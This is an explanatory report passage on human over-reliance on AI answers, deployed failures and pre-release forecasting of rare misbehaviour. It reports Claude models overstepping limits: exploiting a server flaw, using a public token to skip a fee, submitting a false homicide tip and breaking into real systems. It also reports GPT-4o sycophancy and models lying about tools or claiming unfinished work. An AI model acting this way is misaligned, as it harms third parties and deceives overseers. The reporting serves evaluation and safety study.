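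The wording of stated uncertainty has to be accurate, because people also believe it when it isn't. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot reply each, about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or dosing a blood pressure drug. The researchers added a sign of high or low confidence to some replies, regardless of whether the reply was correct. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, high-confidence replies averaged 3.77 and low-confidence replies 3.62. Correct and incorrect replies also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence sign had about the same effect on correct and incorrect replies, so people found a wrong answer with high confidence roughly as believable as a right answer with low confidence.

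People may also misunderstand what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

More detailed scores don't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. People who saw no uncertainty information accepted 82.7% of the right answers and 51.7% of the wrong ones. Shading the words the model had given low probability raised these rates to 88.6% and 57.3%, so people trusted the model more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a single score for the whole answer, the rates were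 76.6% and 55.1%. With a diagram that scored each step of the argument, they were 82.0% and 51.9%, almost the same as with no scores.

None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate, perhaps because the scores were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's own scores, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. People who saw the diagram clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without it, and they searched the web less. They may have seen the diagram as a substitute for checking the answers themselves.

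### Explanations and reasoning traces

An explanation might expose an error by showing how the model reached it, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without helping them tell which were right.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw right and wrong answers from an invented chatbot, with or without an explanation and with or without three links.

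| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both kinds of answer, while sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

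Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil at about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Even if the contradictions caused the drop, people still accepted the answers most of the time.

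Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in some of a model's explanations. They showed each of 800 people an image, a description of a social situation and the model's step-by-step moral judgement of it, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those that left out an important step, compared with 15.5% of sound explanations. Their trust in the system fell when the reasoning was flawed, but only slightly when a step was missing.

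Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but hardly changed how much they trusted the system. A survey of trust alone would have missed this effect. The detection rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, where nobody asks the reader to look for an error.

Reasoning models also produce a *reasoning trace*, the text they write before giving an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared such traces with other explanations. Participants who had finished high school judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

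| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

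In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments on both sides, but the full trace helped them tell right answers from wrong ones equally well. The full trace left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but more so for right ones. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

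Even these comparisons are uncertain. Each group had 25 people, so each percentage rests on about 100 judgements. A difference of about seven points between groups, such as the drop from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily arise by chance.

How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to its value. Participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful 83.0% of the time and the full traces only 56.5%. They judged 66.7% of answers correctly when they found the trace unhelpful, but only 55.8% when they found it helpful. Confusing traces may have made them suspicious of answers that were often wrong.

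*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the idea of two-sided arguments to a debate. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts on a claim over three rounds, and a human judge could question both. The debaters could support their arguments with evidence from reference sources.

Explanations don't always persuade people. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, some of whom saw which parts of the evidence had most influenced an AI's verdict or its certainty. In what appears to be the same experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports average confidence between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 with or without explanations. Participants could use the evidence itself, so the explanations may have added little.

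### Sources and fact-checking buttons

Links to sources help most if people open them, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when people had sources but didn't click. When the chatbot was right, they did so 81.7% of the time, compared with 74.8%. Clicking was therefore associated with being better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just with more doubt, although the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They also took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.1.

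These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people who opened them still usually failed to correct a wrong answer. Links to invented or irrelevant pages would presumably help less. Some participants said that an answer was more credible simply because it had links.

A chatbot can also prompt people to check its answers. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was chattier. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to press a fact-checking button, some could choose whether to press one, and some got neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button, according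 to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Nearly half of the people given the optional button pressed it.

Every reply in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the button would also have reassured people about true replies, as a good checking tool should. The button was optional, so the people who pressed it may already have been suspicious.

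### Paying people to think for themselves

Even a person who can do better than an AI may accept its answer to save effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice with a rule much like the one for reviewers in the contracting paradox. A person who cares only about pay and effort will accept the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

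Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of solving the problem is worth 1 penny. A person would then give up as much as about 17 percentage points of accuracy to avoid that effort, so someone with an 80% chance of solving the problem would accept an answer from an AI that is right only 65% of the time. Raising the stakes reduces the accuracy a person would give up. Holstein and colleagues instead proposed a bonus for people who choose to solve a problem themselves and get it right.

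In a test of the idea, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and everyone saw its suggestion and its confidence. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for solving any image alone. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only when the classifier's confidence was low.

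The flat bonus lowered overall accuracy from 64.3% to 63.2%, while the targeted bonus raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. On images where people tend to do better than the classifier, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, so the benefit came mainly from directing effort to those images. However, people who had the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer images.

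Both bonuses made people accept too few of the classifier's suggestions. On images where the classifier tends to do better, acceptance fell from 73% without a bonus to 52% with the targeted bonus and 30% with the flat one. Accuracy on these images still rose, partly because people could choose to "solve" an image and then enter the classifier's suggestion, which some admitted doing to collect the money. People respond to incentives, as the contracting paradox assumes, but how they respond depends on what the payment rewards.

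Paying for accuracy and giving feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective. This may work better than paying for independence, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

### Remedies that depend on an independent check

Many of these remedies signal when to doubt an answer but leave people to check whether it is wrong, which is easiest for those who already know the subject. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged an answer shown without an explanation correctly 80.0% of the time. Those who said they couldn't solve it were right 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 51% to 59% of the time with one, depending on the type of explanation. Explanations seem to have helped people who couldn't solve the problem themselves, but much less than knowing the subject did.

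Access to source documents can partly make up for a user's lack of knowledge. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, asked 12 people quiz questions about the internal documents of an invented company. Participants saw an AI reply, which often contained a planted error, and could open the documents. They answered 78.1% of the questions correctly with plain replies and 84.4% when the program highlighted doubtful sentences. The score was 87.5% when one colour marked sentences that contradicted the documents and another marked sentences the documents didn't support. Adding explanations of the highlights did not raise the score further (86.9%), although participants tended to rank the more detailed versions as more useful.

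The highlights worked well partly because they were accurate. GPT-5 had compared each reply with the documents and classified 96.5% of the sentences correctly. When the researchers swapped the labels in a smaller follow-up test, people did worse. A chatbot that answers from memory has no documents to check its answer against, so its highlights would have to be based on its own confidence, like the shaded words that failed to help in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

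Access to evidence isn't enough either. Participants in that experiment could search the web and still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Shi and colleagues' raters caught fewer of Claude's mistakes when Claude helped them check. Highlighting can't mark what an answer leaves out. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the hardest flaw for people to notice and the most common flaw in the reasoning of the six models examined in the study.

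## Failures observed in deployed systems

No one can count an error in a deployed system until someone notices it, which may take days or months. The person who notices is often not the person who relied on the answer.

### An update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

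The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could affect many of them.

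OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release, and only one gave any warning.

| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Performance on fixed sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

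The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial then measured users' approval again, partly through the same ratings, and a sycophantic model will tend to do well on such a test. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in the experiments described earlier, where training rewarded answers for convincing people.

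A single reply may not reveal the fault either. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant can't tell from that reply whether the model would have praised almost any plan.

OpenAI could have anticipated this failure better than most. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers weighed good test results against a few testers' unease and released the update, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call".

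That judgement benefits from hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserves. A specific test is easier to act on than a vague feeling, and OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

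### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes failures that took longer to discover. During Anthropic's own tests and internal projects, models acted on other people's real websites. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool.

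Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which described an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

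The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), although Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police had not noticed the tip themselves because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The spam filter stopped the tip from misleading an investigation, but it also prevented detectives from seeing the message and asking where it came from.

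The safeguard that failed was a list of actions Anthropic had prohibited: signing in to websites, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details and sending anything that could do damage. The list didn't mention ordinary forms, and an agent that visits random pages will meet situations that no list covers. A person doing the same job would have known, even without a rule, not to send invented evidence to the police.

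Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The company attributes most of the other actions to "persistence", in which a model works around an obstacle when it should stop. For example, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

Anthropic judged that all of these cases had minimal impact. It has since built tools that blocked every one of them in a test, and has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable. Cutting off access is the stronger measure, because the tools may still miss new kinds of cases.

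### What a search of the records can miss

A developer can search its own records for failures that nobody reported, but the search may be incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

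Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company came across the omitted transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

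The first search had therefore found three of the four serious incidents now known. The wider search makes it much less likely that others remain undiscovered, at least of the kind it was designed to detect. Few people outside a developer can run such a search, because they have neither the transcripts nor the means to scan them.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best public record of people who relied on a wrong answer. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a database of such cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a false citation. With a few exceptions, it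 leaves out allegations, and it doesn't try to track every false citation in court filings.

A senior prosecutor in England recently cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Someone who sees such an answer may not think they have consulted a chatbot, so a warning about chatbots might not make them more careful.

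The invented case was a silent failure, but a lawyer could easily have checked it by looking up the judgment. It reached the court because nobody checked it effectively before the hearing.

Most of the people responsible for such errors in Britain this year were representing themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to the same Guardian report. They may not know that they need to look up a case, or where to do it. Specialists make these mistakes too. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes invented cases in a High Court dispute between tax lawyers, and a barrister who relied on an invented ruling in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies.

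The consequences can be serious for the lawyer and the client. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance case barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after he relied on inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings.

The number of recorded cases has fallen during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered".

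Better models probably explain much of the fall, but the latest figures may still rise as older cases are added. The legal technology company Vaquill (2026) reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October. The database therefore grew by 150 cases in about six weeks, but only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter. If the counts are consistent, at least 33 of the added cases came from earlier periods. By comparison, the drop from the second quarter to the third was 59 cases.

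The United States accounted for 1,492 of Charlotin's 2,184 cases (68%), but he notes that American court records are easier to search. Totals also depend on what each source counts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 cases by October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

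### When people stop checking

Court records show that someone failed to check AI output, but they rarely show why. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 12 regular AI users (four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals) to recall times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully.

Users checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task bored them or mattered little, and when they were confident in the AI. Repeated success also made checking seem less worthwhile. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. This resembles the contracting paradox, except that these users weren't paid to review anything and were weighing their own effort against the chance that a check would find something.

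Participants who were actively working with an AI did not always check its work. They described approving an agent's commands, or telling it to fix problems, while checking only whether the final result seemed to work. One person tested a few functions of a new program and continued without reading the code.

Some participants had deliberately stopped checking the AI's output, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped. One participant started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Someone whose AI makes only errors that go unnoticed may never get such a reminder.

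Twelve people's recollections can't show how common these habits are, but the results of a follow-up experiment are consistent with them. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed a defect when it made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed one that passed the checks, even though they were confident in their work.

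John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 Indian law students how often they compared AI citations with a reliable legal database. Students who had encountered invented citations several times averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, while those who had encountered none averaged 2.8.

John and colleagues suggest that students start checking because of bad experiences, which fits the interviews. But students were surveyed only once, and checking more could instead lead them to notice more invented citations. Suppose two students each receive ten invented citations. One checks five and discovers that they are invented, while the other checks none. The first will report more encounters and more checking than the second, even though no bad experience changed either student's habits.

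In the survey, 81.6% of the students knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, while 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. The students volunteered and reported their own behaviour, so the true rate of checking may be lower than they said.

### Why 1,000 reports can mean almost any failure rate

To turn reported cases into a failure rate, someone has to know how often people used the system and what share of the failures ended up in a report:

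failure rate = reported cases ÷ (number of uses × share of failures reported)

Suppose a database contains 1,000 cases of invented citations. The table shows four invented situations that would all produce this number.

| Documents written with AI | Share of failures reported | Actual failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 million | 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
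| 100 million | 50% | 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The highest rate is 5,000 times the lowest. More cases of the same kind would not settle which rate is right, because the uncertainty is in the other two numbers. Researchers could reduce that uncertainty by taking a random sample of filings, identifying which ones involved AI, and checking every citation in those.

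Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the number of AI-written filings doubles while the failure rate halves, the number of failures stays the same, and a reader of the database would see no improvement. Recorded cases could also fall while lawyers submit as many invented citations as before, if judges no longer find them remarkable enough to discuss in a decision.

In Charlotin's data, the number of cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If lawyers' use of AI grew over the same period and courts were as vigilant as before, the failure rate per use fell by more than 19%. That would support his view that the tools have improved, but his database can't be used to check whether courts stayed as vigilant.

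Reporting also favours failures that are easy to prove, such as invented cases, because anyone can search the public record and find nothing. Other legal errors are harder to detect. John and colleagues also gave three AI services 60 questions on Indian contract law, ten of which involved a 2018 change in the law and related developments. On those ten, ChatGPT was right 70% of the time, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, although ChatGPT had answered every question correctly in two of the more settled areas. The researchers suspect that the models gave too much weight to the many older judgments. Ten questions are very few, but the example shows how an answer can rely on real cases and still be wrong, in which case confirming that the cases exist would not reveal the mistake.

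On 19 of the 60 questions, Meta AI gave a wrong verdict and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10 or higher. Perplexity did so on 9 questions and ChatGPT on 4. The prompt told the services to rule as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have made them sound more confident than they would in ordinary use.

Outside the legal field, failures often leave no public record. A user may never notice that a model changed a figure while editing a long document. Some failures are invisible by nature, such as the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 (discussed in the next section). Reported incidents therefore overrepresent invented citations relative to subtle errors, and a user who learned about AI failures from the news might check that a source exists but not whether it supports the claim.

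### Audits that count every answer

An audit avoids part of this problem because the researchers choose the questions and check every answer, whether or not a user would have complained. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though these tools retrieve real documents before they answer. These rates are compatible with Charlotin's view that court cases are few, because most wrong answers never reach a judge's decision. A lawyer catches the error or doesn't use the answer, or nobody notices.

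In February 2025, the BBC published a study in which it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong dates or numbers.

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a much larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants in 14 languages. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether each answer separated opinion from fact.

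At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

The share of answers with accuracy problems was less than half the 45% figure, which can easily be misread as the share that were false. A missing source makes a claim harder to check, but the claim may still be true. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since AI assistants compete with them for readers. They chose questions about fast-moving news, which are harder than many everyday questions. All four companies have since replaced the models, so the percentages are an outdated guide to current assistants.

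## Forecasting new and rare failures before release

The broadcasters audited assistants that millions of people were already using. Developers would rather have such figures before release. To get them, they need to estimate how often a known failure, such as a false claim to have searched the web, will occur in a new model, and to identify failures that nobody has described yet. Several research teams have forecast the rates of known failures and checked their forecasts, but few have tried to identify new failures in advance.

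### What a clean test leaves open

As Kaur's calculations showed, a test on random inputs that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit after n trials is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If a developer sees no failures in 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%, because a model with that failure rate would still pass every trial about 5% of the time.

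Now suppose the model fails once in a million uses. The 3,000 trials would miss this failure 99.7% of the time. But over ten million uses, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%, and the average number of failures is ten. The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out such a rate by direct testing, and every trial would have to resemble real use and be judged correctly.

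### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare failures from tests much smaller than real use. They scored each test query by the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These scores show how close the worst queries came to producing it, even if every reply in the test was harmless.

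Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest scores, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest score grows in a regular way with the number of queries:

−log(highest probability among n queries) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k are estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In the invented example below, the logarithm shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

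| Number of queries | Highest probability among them | −log₁₀ of that probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 4 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 2.25 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 1.69 | Forecast |

No query in this test produced the behaviour more than once in 1,000 tries, but in a deployment of 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one query to produce it about once in every 50 tries.

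Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries written by a language model, which asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful reply.

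The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, but some very large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false reassurance.

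In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half its attempts.

These experiments simulated deployment with further queries from the same source as the test queries. Real users and attackers change what they ask as models change, and Jones and colleagues did not test the method under that change. They also never forecast more than about 1,000 times beyond the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation.

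Relying on a fixed sentence is another weakness, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April 2026, instead estimates how often a model gives harmful replies of any wording. The researchers altered a model's activations to create an unsafe version that often gives such replies, then used importance sampling, described earlier, to estimate the original model's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

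Testing a model with one reply per question can miss many harmful replies. When the researchers took only Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one. An automated judge labelled the replies, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the questions even if every reply were harmless. But the judge flagged at least one reply to only 17.9% of the questions for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama's result.

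Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings of that question, the estimated chance was 19%. A developer therefore can't judge the risk of a topic from one phrasing.

The researchers used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to forecast the worst risks among the other 70%, and the forecasts closely matched the results. However, they split the questions at random, so rewordings of the same question could fall in both groups. Forecasting the risk for new topics would be harder. The method also requires access to a model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on fairly small open models.

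### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation starts from what users really write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply.
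3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. A grading model checks every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to train on their data, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

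The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unacceptable content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. None of the 20 covers honest factual mistakes. "Fabricated facts" counts only cases where the model's written reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. The forecasts therefore don't show how often a model will give a wrong dose when nothing in its reasoning indicates the error.

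Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled almost 100% of the study's traditional tests as tests.

### How good the forecasts were

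Williams and colleagues tested how well the simulation predicts whether a problem will become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing method, which uses difficult prompts that have drawn misbehaviour from earlier models. When the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing method did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

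These percentages come from only 13 cases, and in nine of them the researchers ran the simulation after they already had data from the release. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts drew no bad replies from any of the models and so gave no prediction. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

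Estimating the rate itself is harder. Across three releases, the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a typical behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
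|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the previous model's rate. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common.

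Developers could forecast with far less effort by assuming that every rate will stay the same as last time. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score gives a lot of weight to common behaviours, and the simulation would have had the better average without its large error on fabricated facts. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers can't tell beforehand which rates will change, so the simulation is most useful as a warning of large changes.

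The researchers preregistered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. They improved the simulation after the release and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The results above come from the April forecasts. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change.

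Williams and colleagues also corrected two errors in their comparison data after seeing the results. Both errors had favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the simulation still gave better rate estimates than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but they say this should not count as confirming their hypothesis.

### Calculator hacking

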